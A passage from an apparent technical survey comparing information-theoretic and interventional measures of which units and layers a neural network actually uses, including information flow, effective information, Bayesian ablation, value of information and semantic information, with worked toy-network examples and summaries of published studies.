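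All these figures depend on the definition of shared information and on corrections for limited data. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025) offer several definitions in *MINT*, their software package for such analyses. They warn that the error from having too few trials can be as large as the true value. The correction matters a great deal for quantities of a few thousandths of a bit.

### The unused copy scores a full bit

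In the three-unit network, let S be the pair of inputs, R one hidden unit and C the output. The intersection information is 1 bit for h1, which the output copies, and 0 for h2, which holds the unused input B. This improves on decoding, but h3, the unused copy of A, also scores 1 bit, because the formula depends only on how often each combination of S, R and C occurs. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't show whether activity transmits information or only correlates with other activity that does, and they propose combining it with interventions.

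The problem is worse in artificial networks, because most have no internal noise and the whole input therefore determines the output. The bracket in the definition of shared information equals I(R; C) − I(R; C | S). If S is the whole input, the last term is zero, because S determines C. Both terms of the formula then equal I(R; C), so intersection information is just the mutual information between the unit and the output. It can still add information if S is one property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, but it remains a measure of correlation.

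The measure can also miss information that the network uses. Suppose hidden unit g1 is 1 when A and B differ, hidden unit g2 copies B, and the output is 1 when g1 and g2 differ. The output then equals A. Since B is a fair coin, g1 alone is unrelated to the output, and its intersection information is zero. Yet flipping g1 always flips the output. Pica and colleagues state that activity with no intersection information can't contribute to the task. That seems too strong when the recording covers only part of a code spread over several units.

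### Setting the cause at random

An intervention separates h1 from h3. The simplest way to express the result in bits is to replace observed probabilities with Pearl's interventional ones in the formula for mutual information. Ay and Polani did this in 2008 and called the result information flow. As O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, present it, the flow from U to V is, for variables with a finite number of values,

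I(U → V) = Σ p(u) Σ p(v | do(u)) log₂ [ p(v | do(u)) / p*(v) ]

where p*(v) = Σ p(u) p(v | do(u)) is the average distribution of V over all the settings of U. A researcher picks a value u as often as it normally occurs, sets U to it whatever the input, and calculates how much V then reveals about the setting.

If someone sets h1 to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, the output equals the result of the toss, so the flow from h1 to the output is 1 bit. Setting h2 or h3 the same way leaves the output equal to A, which is unrelated to the toss, so the flow from either is 0 bits.

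Redundancy lowers the flow measured from a single unit. In the OR version of the network, where the output is 1 if h1 or h3 is 1, setting h1 to 1 always produces a 1, while setting it to 0 leaves the output equal to A. The flow from each unit alone is 0.31 bits. If the researcher sets both units together, always giving them matching values as in normal use, the flow is 1 bit. The flows from single units therefore don't add up to the flow from the pair.

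Information flow from a single unit also fails to detect g1's effect on the output. Setting g1 changes the output, but whether the output becomes 0 or 1 depends on B, so averaged over B the output carries no information about the setting. Ay and Polani's second definition solves this by also setting other units, W. The researcher calculates the flow from U to V with W fixed at each of its values, then averages the results. With g2 held fixed, the flow from g1 to the output is 1 bit. In the OR network, the flow from h1 with h3 held fixed is half a bit, because h1 completely determines the output when h3 is 0 and has no effect when h3 is 1. The unused copy in the original network still scores 0 with h1 held fixed.

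### Effective information

Effective information has the same form, but the researcher sets the cause to each of its possible values equally often instead of as often as it occurs. Tononi and Sporns introduced the measure in 2003, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed it further. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, applied it to the connections from one layer, L₁, to the next, L₂:

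EI = I(L₁; L₂) under do(L₁ = maximum entropy)

"Maximum entropy" means every unit in L₁ takes random values, spread evenly over its range and independent of the other units. Marrow and colleagues estimate the mutual information by dividing each unit's range into a fixed number of bins.

The effective information of a single connection between two units can fall as the connection's weight grows. If the receiving unit has a sigmoid activation function, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, effective information peaks at a weight of about 2.7. With a much larger weight, almost every setting of the first unit pushes the second close to 1, so the second unit's value carries little information about the first's. The size of a weight is therefore a poor measure of how much information passes through the connection.

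Connections can also overlap. Marrow and colleagues calculate the effective information of each connection by itself and call the sum the layer's sensitivity. Whatever is lost when the connections act together is its degeneracy:

EI = sensitivity − degeneracy

In the OR network, h1 and h3 would each pass 1 bit to the output on their own, so the sensitivity is 2 bits. When both units vary at random, three of the four combinations give an output of 1, so the output carries only 0.81 bits about them, and the degeneracy is the remaining 1.19 bits.

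Marrow and colleagues tracked these quantities while small networks learned. The iris networks classified irises from four measurements and had two hidden layers of five units. The digit networks classified the handwritten digits 0 to 4, shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, and had two hidden layers of six units. They trained each kind three times. Effective information changed most when the network's error was falling fastest, and was roughly flat later, when the network was only fitting the training data more closely. In many hidden and output layers, sensitivity rose first and degeneracy followed. The layers of the digit network came to differ from one another more than those of the iris network, which has an easier task. When they added unnecessary hidden layers, those layers' sensitivity and degeneracy hardly changed during training.

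They suggest that this differentiation between layers may help networks perform well on new data, but the evidence is thin. Weights change most when the error falls fastest, so almost any quantity calculated from the weights would probably show the same timing. Two tasks with three runs each are too few to establish that harder tasks cause more differentiation.

The calculation also requires a lot of computing power. With eight bins per unit, a layer of six units has 262,144 possible states, and Marrow and colleagues needed ten million random settings for a stable estimate. A layer of a modern language model has thousands of units.

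Effective information between neighbouring layers also differs from use. In the three-unit network, random inputs A and B pass 2 bits to the hidden layer, one of them through h2, but only 1 bit reaches the output. B causally affects h2, but that connection has no effect on behaviour. To find out what the network uses, a researcher has to measure the effect on the output.

### Which states to set

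Marrow and colleagues chose random settings because mutual information calculated from recordings changes with the data, and they wanted a property of the network that would hold for any data set. The objection is that a network never enters most of these states, so the measure may give weight to effects that never occur.

The four-unit network shows how large the error can be. Its output is h1 + 2·h4, and the dormant unit h4 is 0 on every input. The table shows each measure applied to one unit at a time, with values of 0 and 1.

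| Unit | Intersection information | Information flow to the output | Effective information on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, used | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| h2, copy of B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h3, unused copy of A | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| h4, dormant | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

Effective information gives h4 the same score as h1, because setting h4 to 1 moves the output into a range it never otherwise reaches. Information flow gives h4 a score of 0, because it uses only the values that occur. The bit that effective information assigns to h4 is useful for understanding how the network might behave on unfamiliar inputs, or what a saboteur could do to it, but is misleading as an account of what the network does in ordinary use.

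Choosing settings at random also requires a range. Some common activation functions have no upper limit, and no distribution can spread evenly over an infinite range, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. The result in bits depends partly on that choice.

A drawback of using the states that occur is that rare events receive very little weight. If a unit is active on one input in a thousand and completely determines the output whenever it is active, its information flow still can't exceed its entropy, about 0.011 bits. Its effective information could be a full bit. How much the rare case matters also depends on what is at stake, which no measure in bits takes into account.

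The combination of unit values must also be natural, not only each value by itself. In the OR network, setting h1 to 1 while h3 is 0 creates a combination that no input produces. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues argue that the effect of a change is meaningful only if the changed combination occurs in the data. Their example is a loan applicant who is told that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan.

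Their own method explains image classifiers by changing the input instead of the hidden units. They train a second network to generate images from a few independent factors, rewarding both realism and a large information flow from some of the factors to the classifier's answer. In their illustration, a colour classifier's answer changes when the colour factor is changed, but not when the shape factor is. Because the factors are independent and nothing in the model causes them, setting a factor has the same effect as observing it, so information flow equals ordinary mutual information.

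The same rule would prevent the most useful experiment on hidden units. No input makes h1 and h3 differ, so a researcher restricted to natural combinations could never find out which one the network uses. The best compromise for separating copies seems to be to give each unit a value it takes naturally, but in combinations that don't occur naturally. Setting whole groups of units to states that occur together makes more sense when the question is about normal operation.

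### Predicting the effect of pruning

Nobody can try every intervention in a brain or a large artificial network, so it would help if recordings could indicate where to intervene. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues tested this idea in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021), using artificial networks, where they could check each prediction.

Despite its name, their measure, M-information flow, needs no intervention. M is the "message", the variable whose path through the network they want to follow. The flow at a unit with activation X is

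F_M = max over groups G of I(M; X | G)

where G is any group of other units in the same layer, including the empty group. Taking the maximum lets the measure detect a code like that of g1 and g2. Alone, g1 carries nothing about A, but it carries a full bit once g2 is known. The flow along a connection is the unit's flow multiplied by the absolute size of the connection's weight.

Venkatesh and colleagues give two examples showing that this can fail in either direction. A unit may carry a lot of information about the message but have no outgoing connections, like h3 in the three-unit network. Multiplying by the weight corrects that case, since the weight from h3 to the output is 0, but it wouldn't help in a deeper network if h3 fed a unit that the output ignored.

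In the other example, a unit that carries no information about the message controls whether the message gets through. Let M be 0 or 1, let W be independent of M and equal to 0 or −2, and let the output be M + W, or 0 if that sum is negative. When W is 0 the output equals M, and when W is −2 the output is always 0. If both values of M and both values of W are equally likely, the output carries 0.31 bits about M. Removing W raises this to 1 bit, although no information about M flows through W.

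Venkatesh and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of three data sets. They measured how two messages flowed through each network. One was the correct answer, and the other was a protected attribute, such as sex, that should not influence the answer. They then removed each connection in turn and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and in its bias, meaning the information its output carried about the protected attribute. The first data set was artificial. The second came from the 1994 US census, and the networks had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers selected the records so that two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women earned more than that. The third contained handwritten digits, with odd or even as the protected attribute.

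The table gives the correlation between a connection's flow and the change in accuracy or bias after its removal. A negative number means that removing connections with more flow reduced accuracy or bias more.

| Data and network | Accuracy, first layer | Accuracy, last layer | Bias, first layer | Bias, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, one hidden layer | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.47 | −0.03 |
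| Census, one hidden layer | −0.77 | −0.11 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| Census, two hidden layers | −0.57 | −0.04 | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Digits, five hidden layers | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.12 |

In the small networks, flow predicted the effects of removing early connections moderately well. The strongest correlation, −0.77, accounts for about 59% of the variation between connections. Flow predicted very little in the last layer. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because two output units encode the same yes-or-no answer and each connection reaches only one of them.

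In the digit network, the correlations were all close to zero. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing one connection from a larger network has too small an effect to measure. That would be a serious limitation, since this network had only six units in each hidden layer. But for the digits they also used a faster estimate of information, which assumes that the variables are normally distributed. The same estimate had given erratic results on the artificial data, where the relations were nonlinear, so it may partly explain the low correlations.

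It isn't clear how much of the success in small networks comes from the information and how much from the weights, since removing a connection with a large weight tends to have a large effect whatever information it carries. A second experiment gives better evidence that the information matters, because it depends on telling bias from accuracy, which can't be done from the size of the weights alone. Venkatesh and colleagues gradually weakened the units or connections with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow. On the artificial data, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points while accuracy fell by about 2. When they chose targets by the opposite ratio, accuracy eventually fell and bias rose. In one of the census networks, random choices gave results between the two.

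Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that M-information flow can identify connections worth testing, and that conclusion is fair for small networks. This doesn't make it a measure of use, since the test still depends on removing those connections and seeing what happens.

### A distribution over ablations

Removing connections one at a time can miss redundancy. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, treat the choice of what to remove as a random variable. A mask is a list that marks each unit as kept or set to 0. An ordinary ablation study asks how likely the network is to succeed with a given mask. As the 2025 preprint of the paper explains, Bayesian ablation reverses the question and asks which masks are likely, given that the network succeeded:

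P(mask | correct, task) ∝ P(correct | task, mask) × P(mask)

If the network needs a group of units, masks that remove the group will be rare among the successes.

In the three-unit network, suppose that all eight masks are equally likely at first and that a mask succeeds if the masked network answers every input correctly. Four masks succeed, and all of them keep h1. h2 and h3 are each missing from half of the successful masks, the same share as among all eight, so success provides no evidence that the network needs them.

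In the OR network, the whole distribution of successful masks also shows that h1 and h3 can replace each other. The masks keep both units, only h1, or only h3, each with probability one-third. Because they never remove both, knowing whether a mask keeps h1 gives 0.25 bits of information about whether it keeps h3.

Because the result is a probability distribution, Nam and colleagues can apply information theory to it. They propose measures of how widely a network spreads its representation of a task, how complex that representation is, and how much the network reuses the same units for several purposes. The bits measure uncertainty about which units the task needs rather than how much information passes through a unit, so they aren't directly comparable with information flow. The method also sets units to 0, so, as with ordinary ablation, a different replacement value could change the result.

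### Decomposing information with a pathway blocked

In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) applied partial information decomposition to two versions of LLaVA, a large model (about 7 billion parameters) that answers questions about images. LLaVA turns the image into a series of vectors and processes them together with the words of the question. At each layer, Wu and colleagues averaged the activations at the image positions and, separately, at the question positions. They then divided the information that the two averages carry about the answer into shared, unique and complementary parts.

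The decomposition can't be calculated exactly for thousands of activations. Wu and colleagues first reduced the number of dimensions, then trained a reversible network to make the data follow a normal distribution, for which the decomposition has known formulas. They describe the result as a stable stand-in for the true decomposition.

In both models and across six kinds of question, information unique to the image positions was highest in the early layers and declined with depth. At the last layer, about 82% of the information about the answer was unique to the question positions, about 6% was unique to the image positions, and less than 2% was complementary. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates image information into its representation of the question early on, instead of combining image and text at the end. Much of the information unique to the question positions may have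 come from the image, since "unique" describes only where the information is.

These figures come from observation, so, as with intersection information, a copy that the model ignores would still count in full. Wu and colleagues therefore blocked the attention that carries information from the image to the question and recalculated the decomposition. As they had predicted, more information stayed at the image positions, the complementary part grew and the total rose. The effects were strongest for questions that depend most on the image.

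The first result is good evidence that the blocked pathway normally moves visual information to the question positions. It doesn't show how much of that information the model uses when it answers, because the decomposition describes the activations and not their effect on the output. The rise in the total is harder to interpret. Blocking a pathway gives the model no new information about the image or the question, so if the full activations already identify the input, as they usually do, their total information about the answer can't increase. The rise must then come from the averaging and the other simplifications. It means that the answer became easier to recover from the two averages, which can happen without the model making more use of them. Wu and colleagues instead read the rise as a result of compensating for the lost pathway.

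## Value of information: what the network would lose

A measure in bits gives equal weight to a bit about whether a mushroom is poisonous and a bit about whether its stem leans left or right. Decision theory weighs information by what someone would lose without it. The decision analyst Ronald Howard gave this idea its standard form in 1966. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best choice made with the information, minus the expected payoff of the best choice made without it. If Y is the information and a is an action,

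value of Y = E[ max over a of E(payoff | a, Y) ] − max over a of E(payoff | a)

The outer average in the first term covers everything that Y might turn out to be.

The witness who reports a hidden coin toss with 75% accuracy supplies 0.19 bits. If a correct call pays £1 and a wrong one pays nothing, a listener can expect £0.50 without the report and £0.75 with it, so the report is worth £0.25. The report's value changes if a correct call of heads pays £10 and a correct call of tails still pays £1. Even after a report of tails, heads has a 25% chance, so calling heads is worth £2.50 on average and calling tails only £0.75. The listener should call heads whatever the witness reports, so the report is worth nothing even though it still supplies 0.19 bits.

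Mutual information and V-information are both values of information for someone rewarded only for accurate probabilities. Suppose a person states a probability for each outcome, and their payoff is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurs. The value of Y, in bits, is then its mutual information with the outcome. If the person can only use readers from a limited class V, the value is the V-information.

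Howard's value of information is never negative, because a good decision-maker can ignore information that doesn't help. But the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights and process whatever they receive, so information can make the network's output worse. Statistical physics has a definition that suits such systems.

### Information that keeps a system in existence

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, set out to separate the information that matters to a physical system from mere correlation. In place of a payoff they use the system's own continued existence. They divide the world into a system X and its environment Y, which start out correlated at time 0 and then affect each other until some later time τ. A viability function measures how far the system still exists at that time. They choose the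 negative entropy of its state:

V = −H(X_τ)

The reasoning is that an organism has vastly more possible dead states than living ones. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of around 2 to the power of 46 million. If the entropy is high, the probability is spread over so many states that very little of it can fall on the living ones. Low entropy is necessary for survival but doesn't guarantee it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also acknowledge that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the measure would not detect a change from one into the other. One could instead measure the probability that the system is in a viable state, but that would require a list of the viable states.

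To find out what the correlation contributes, they compare the actual system with one whose initial correlation with the environment has been scrambled:

p(x₀, y₀) → p(x₀) p(y₀)

Each state of the system and each state of the environment remains as common as before, but the pairing between them becomes random. The laws by which they affect each other stay the same. The value of the information is the resulting drop in viability:

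ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Swapping rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many are intact a year later, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value. The same is true of hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm sea and checked an hour later. But when birds that remember where they hid food are moved to a random forest, they can't find their stores, and more of them die within the year.

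### Keeping only what matters

ΔV covers all of the information at once. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system with 1,001 bits of information about its environment, of which one bit gives the location of its food and the rest have no effect on its survival. To isolate the one bit, they scramble part of the correlation. A function φ sorts the states of the environment into groups, and the system's state then depends only on the group:

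p̂(x₀ | y₀) = p(x₀ | φ(y₀))

If every state has its own group, nothing changes. If all states share one group, this is the full scrambling. Any grouping in between retains I(X₀; φ(Y₀)) bits. The optimal intervention is the grouping that retains the fewest bits while leaving viability at its actual level, and the bits it retains are the semantic information:

S = min over φ of I(X₀; φ(Y₀)), subject to V(φ) = V(actual)

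In the example S is 1 bit. Dividing S by the total information gives the semantic efficiency, here 1/1,001.

One example is a simulated agent in a row of five locations. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly which location holds the food, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. It moves towards the food and eats as soon as it is within one step. If the food is in any of the three central locations, the agent can eat at once, so it loses nothing if its information no longer distinguishes those three. The optimal intervention removes that distinction and retains 1.37 bits, an efficiency of about 0.6.

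Full scrambling lowered viability after five time steps by 22.1 bits, almost ten times the information the agent had. The loss can be larger because it measures a change in the entropy of the agent's future, while the agent's information is about the food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert gave the dead state an internal entropy of 100 bits. The food is at one end of the row two-fifths of the time, and three-fifths of random targets then fail to take the agent towards it, so scrambling should starve about 24% of agents. That would account for about 24 bits, close to the reported loss. Giving the dead state 200 bits would roughly double the value of the information but leave the semantic information at 1.37 bits, so semantic information depends less on such choices.

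In a second version, the agent moves away from the food, and the value of its information is −13.7 bits. When the food is at one end, this agent always goes the wrong way if its information is accurate, but sometimes goes the right way by chance if its information is random. The semantic information is still 1.37 bits, because the definition requires viability to stay the same, whether it is high or low. Semantic information therefore includes harmful information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count this as a merit, since philosophers have long required a theory of meaning to allow for mistakes.

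### A forager with a noisy sensor

The agent in a row of five locations barely tests the theory. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, applied it to a more realistic problem in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023). Their forager moves across a square at constant speed, burning fuel, while food appears at random places and decays. It detects food within a distance R, turns towards it and travels straight until it comes within a smaller distance r of some food, which it collects. It dies when its fuel runs out, and viability is its expected lifetime.

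The researchers scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor. With noise η, the direction it takes is wrong by a random angle of up to η half-turns either way. At η = 0 the sensor is perfect, and at η = 1 the direction is completely random. They measured the information with transfer entropy, which is the information that the environment's present state gives about the system's next state, beyond what the system's own present state gives. For each detection it comes to

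T = log₂(1/η)

They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. Small amounts of noise made almost no difference to the forager's lifetime, but beyond a certain level its lifetime fell steeply. Geometry gives the position of this threshold. A forager heading for food at the edge of its range will still pass within r of it if the error in its direction is no more than arcsin(r/R), so the critical noise is

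η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

In the main simulations, R was four times r, so the permitted error was 14.5 degrees, the critical noise was about 0.08, and the forager needed about 3.64 bits per detection. A perfect sensor would supply infinitely many bits, because an exact direction has infinitely many digits, but almost all of them would be useless to the forager.

With noise below the threshold, runs lasted about 750 time steps on average, roughly as long as 15 full tanks of fuel would last. According to a formula that agreed well with the simulations, a forager with a completely random sensor, starting with half a tank, would last only as long as 0.83 of a full tank. The threshold stayed the same at different speeds and with four different ways of searching for food.

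Sowinski and colleagues also calculated how much viability each additional bit adds. An extra bit adds little for a nearly blind forager, which dies soon anyway, or for one whose sensor is already good enough. The gain per bit is greatest near the threshold. An average value per bit, such as ΔV divided by the total information, hides this variation.

The simulations also reveal a difficulty with the definition of semantic information, which requires viability to stay the same. Lifetimes fell slightly even below the threshold, because a forager with imperfect aim travels a little further to reach its food. Taken literally, the definition would rule out even this harmless noise. A useful figure therefore needs a stated tolerance, such as a 1% drop in viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert introduced a very small tolerance by rounding their results to five decimal places.

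### From an environment to a hidden layer

Applying this method inside a neural network changes the problem. The original method concerns a system and its environment, whereas a hidden layer is one part of a system, and the input is not its environment in any ordinary sense. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest measuring how information between a system's internal parts affects its viability, but they leave this to future work.

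Others have already replaced viability with a task. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* considers artificial cells, which are not alive, and proposes to score them on predefined tasks, such as producing a toxin against cancer cells in response to a chemical signal. McGregor (2025), in *Embodied Sensorimotor (Hyper)intensionality*, goes further and imagines scrambling a person's internal state. Alice must multiply a number N by 317 in her head. Before anyone tells her N, she swallows a capsule with N written inside it. An observer who could examine her stomach would learn N, but replacing the number in the capsule with a random one wouldn't affect her answer. Scrambling her brain state after she has heard N would ruin her performance. The capsule is like h3, the unused copy of A in the three-unit network.

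For a network, the activations H of a layer take the place of the system's initial state, and the input takes the place of the environment. The later layers supply the laws that turn one into the other, and an average score U on some task replaces viability:

value = U(actual) − U(scrambled)

A researcher scrambles the layer by replacing its activations on each input with its activations on another input chosen at random, which amounts to resample ablation. To scramble it partially, the researcher chooses the other input only from the same group.

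In the three-unit network, the hidden layer carries 2 bits about the input, A and B. Scrambling the whole layer lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.5, so its information is worth 0.5 in accuracy. Scrambling activations only among inputs with the same A makes h2 random, but the output is still always correct. Grouping the inputs this way retains 1 bit, and any grouping that retained less would mix inputs that require different answers. The layer therefore has 1 bit of semantic information and an efficiency of 0.5.

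The framework also gives the content of a particular state. When h1 and h3 are 1 and h2 is 0, an outside reader can infer that A is 1 and B is 0. Under the optimal intervention, the same activations imply only that A is 1, because B is now equally likely to be 0 or 1. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this remaining implication the state's semantic content. They note that there may be several optimal interventions, as when a system has information about two food sources but time to reach only one. Each intervention then gives the same amount of semantic information but different content.

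Nobody can try every grouping in a large network, since even five inputs can be grouped in 52 ways and ten in 115,975. A researcher would have to propose a grouping, such as sorting pictures by the breed of dog they show, and check whether swaps within each group leave the score unchanged. If the score stays the same, the information retained is an upper limit on the semantic information, since a coarser grouping might also work. For a network that produces its output over many steps, the result also depends on when the researcher measures the score. A language model's information about how a story will end might have no effect on the next word but a large effect a page later.

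### What a partial loss costs

A researcher can also degrade a unit gradually, as Sowinski and colleagues did with the forager's sensor. Suppose the value of h1 flips with probability ε on each run. The information it retains about A is

I = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and accuracy is 1 − ε. With ε = 0.11, about half a bit remains and accuracy is 0.89. Losing half of the information has therefore cost 0.11 in accuracy, and losing the other half would cost a further 0.39.

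Information is most valuable here when the network has little of it. The first hundredth of a bit raises accuracy from 0.5 to about 0.56, whereas the last hundredth raises it by less than 0.001. The forager can tolerate errors of up to 14.5 degrees because the food is still within reach, but this network has no range of noise that does almost no harm, because every flip produces a wrong answer. Losing the same number of bits can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on how much error the rest of the system tolerates.

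The score also depends on what "without the information" means. Howard's definition assumes the decision-maker does the best they can without it, but scrambling makes the network act on false information. Suppose A is 1 on 90% of inputs instead of half. A network that always answered 1 would be right 90% of the time. If the researcher scrambles h1, the output is still 1 on 90% of runs but matches A only by chance, so accuracy is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. The information is worth 0.10 by Howard's definition and 0.18 by scrambling. Replacing h1 with the constant that does the least damage, as in Li and Janson's optimal ablation, also gives 0.10.

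The gap can be much larger when the score takes confidence into account. One such score is log loss, which is −log₂ p bits when the network gives the correct answer probability p. If A is fair again and the network gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.999, scrambling h1 raises the average loss from almost nothing to 4.98 bits. An even guess would give a loss of only 1 bit. The unit carries 1 bit of information, and the other 3.98 bits of loss come from confident mistakes. A large drop in performance after scrambling is therefore good evidence that the network uses the information, but it can greatly exaggerate how much that information would help a system that could adapt.

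### Why a whole layer is too much to scramble

If a researcher scrambles an entire layer and the later layers have no other source of input, the network produces the output for a different input, so the score falls by the same amount whichever layer the researcher chooses. If every layer also keeps different inputs apart, the groupings that preserve the score are the same at every layer and retain the same number of bits. Value and semantic information then describe the network's overall behaviour rather than any particular layer. Mutual information had the same weakness as a way to compare layers.

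McGregor makes a similar criticism using Alice's arithmetic. Suppose N is 245. After Alice hears the number, but before she does the calculation, her brain state determines N. Afterwards it determines the answer, 77,665. But each number determines the other, so her state has the same semantic content before and after. The framework doesn't capture that the information is now in a form she can put straight into words, and McGregor offers no formal measure of this change. Philosophers draw a related distinction between sentences that are true in exactly the same circumstances but express different beliefs.

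V-information supplies part of what is missing for neural networks, because computation can increase it. A simple reader can extract the answer 77,665 only after the calculation. A researcher could therefore use V-information to find the layer where an answer becomes easy to read, and use scrambling to check whether the network's score depends on it.

To locate the information within a layer, each part has to be scrambled separately. In the three-unit network, this gives h1 a value of 0.5 in accuracy, and h2 and h3 a value of 0 each. As in any other ablation, backup components and self-repair can hide a unit's importance.

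### Changed behaviour and worse behaviour

A network's behaviour can change without getting worse. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, drops viability and measures only the change. One of his examples is the Buddha, whose teachings transformed much of the world but probably did little for his own survival or that of his family line. A measure based on his viability would miss most of the teachings' effect.

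Bartlett starts a system from a known state, lets it run until time τ, and records the probabilities p of its possible final states. He then scrambles some information, runs the system again and obtains p̂. His measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, divided by the number of bits scrambled:

χ = [ ½ D(p ‖ m) + ½ D(p̂ ‖ m) ] / bits scrambled

Here m is the average of p and p̂, and D is the KL divergence. In the three-unit network with A = 1, the output is always 1. If a coin toss replaces h1, the output is 1 half the time. The divergence is 0.31 bits, and since the researcher scrambled 1 bit, χ is also 0.31. For h2 and h3, χ is 0.

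It matters that the input stays fixed, because across all inputs the output equals 1 half the time both before and after the scrambling. For the same reason, the negative entropy of the output would be a poor substitute for viability in this network. The entropy is 1 bit either way, so h1 would seem to have no value even though the output depends on it completely.

The difference between change and loss is easiest to see when the network stays the same and the task varies. If the output always copies h1, replacing h1 with a coin toss alters half of the outputs, whatever the task.

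| What the output should be | Accuracy before | Accuracy after scrambling h1 | Value of the information in h1 | Outputs that change | Semantic information in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Half | 1 bit |
| The opposite of A | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Half | 1 bit |
| 1 if A and B differ, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Half | 0 |

In the second row, the network is like the agent that moves away from its food: it depends on the information but would do better without it. In the third row, the network is always right when B is 0 and always wrong when B is 1. Scrambling h1 lowers its accuracy by 0.5 when B is 0 and raises it by 0.5 when B is 1. These changes cancel out, so the information seems to have no value even though it determines every answer.

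A network can therefore use information that has a value of zero. Measuring the change in the output as well would reveal this, as would calculating the value separately for different groups of inputs. Change alone is a poor guide to importance, because it can be as large for a language model's switch from "large" to "big" as for a switch from a safe dose to a fatal one. Researchers can measure change to find out whether the network uses some information, and value to find out what it would lose without it.

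### Whose goal the score expresses

A task score is the kind of goal that Kolchinsky and Wolpert set out to avoid. They object that when a scientist assigns a goal to a system, the resulting information has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. This objection applies fully to an image classifier, because it continues to exist whether or not it recognises a cat, and a wrong answer doesn't change its weights.

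Their own viability function is open to a milder form of the same objection because, as they admit, the scientist chooses it. They give three reasons why it is still better than an ordinary goal: it applies to any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy; continued existence is a condition for achieving almost any other goal; and it may be possible to derive the function from how the system and its environment behave, without anyone choosing it. Sowinski and colleagues, by contrast, describe viability as defined from within the system.

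The first two reasons clearly don't carry over to a score for recognising cats. The third might, if a network's training loss counts as its own goal. The loss is a better candidate than a score invented afterwards, because it explains why the network has its weights. But this argument appeals to the network's history. Some philosophers make a similar appeal when they hold that a small dark spot means a fly to a frog because snapping at such spots helped its ancestors to survive. On this approach, two networks with identical weights would have different goals if engineers had trained them on different losses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject the approach too, since they want a definition that depends only on how a system behaves now.

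It seems best to define the value of a layer's information relative to a stated score, without claiming that the score belongs to the network. V-information is similarly defined for a representation relative to a stated class of readers. This is enough for someone who wants to know what users would lose if the network could no longer recognise cats, but it doesn't show that the information means anything to the network.

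### Information that matters only in combination

The value of a single unit can also depend on what the researcher scrambles it against. In the network that recovers A by comparing g1 with g2, g1 alone is unrelated to A. Replacing g1 with a coin toss still lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.5, so g1 has value even though the information flow from g1 alone is zero. A researcher who scrambled g1 only against A would miss this value, because the two are already uncorrelated, so g1 has to be scrambled against the whole input.

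In *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, Schwarcz (2026) connects this kind of case with semantic information. Suppose a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards, chooses 0 or 1 and is rewarded only if its choice differs from a hidden bit. If it chooses at random, its actions carry no information about the reward on their own, but they carry 1 bit once the hidden bit is known. This difference is called interaction information. Scrambling the agent's information about the hidden bit leaves it with a reward half the time, so that information is semantic in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense, with reward in place of survival.

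None of these studies of semantic information calculates the value of a layer inside a trained network. Bartlett names neural networks as a possible application but gives no numerical example. Schwarcz trains networks but measures how variables in their environment interact, not what their layers contain.

In Schwarcz's task, a few hidden variables jointly determine the probabilities of a stream of observations, and an observer must infer the value of one of them. An optimal observer keeps track of the probability of every combination of values. A naive observer averages over the other variables and updates its beliefs about each one separately. The measure, called factorization regret, is the divergence between their beliefs about the variable in question:

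regret = D(optimal beliefs ‖ naive beliefs)

The optimal beliefs are the true probabilities given the observations, so this divergence is also the expected increase in log loss for the naive observer, who ignores how the variables interact. It is therefore a value of information in Howard's sense for someone rewarded for accurate probabilities.

Schwarcz then compared two kinds of recurrent network, which process observations one after another and keep a memory of them. Fully trained networks matched the optimal observer. Echo state networks, whose internal connections stay random while training adjusts only the output weights, did no better than the naive observer. The gap disappeared when only one variable was relevant and so there were no interactions to ignore. In the other cases, it remained even when both kinds of network had the same number of trainable weights.

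With two interacting variables, the echo state networks and the naive observer assigned the correct answer a below-chance probability at the end of a substantial share of runs. The observations had negative value on those runs, because an observer that ignored them would have done better.

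## Where the measures disagree on the same network

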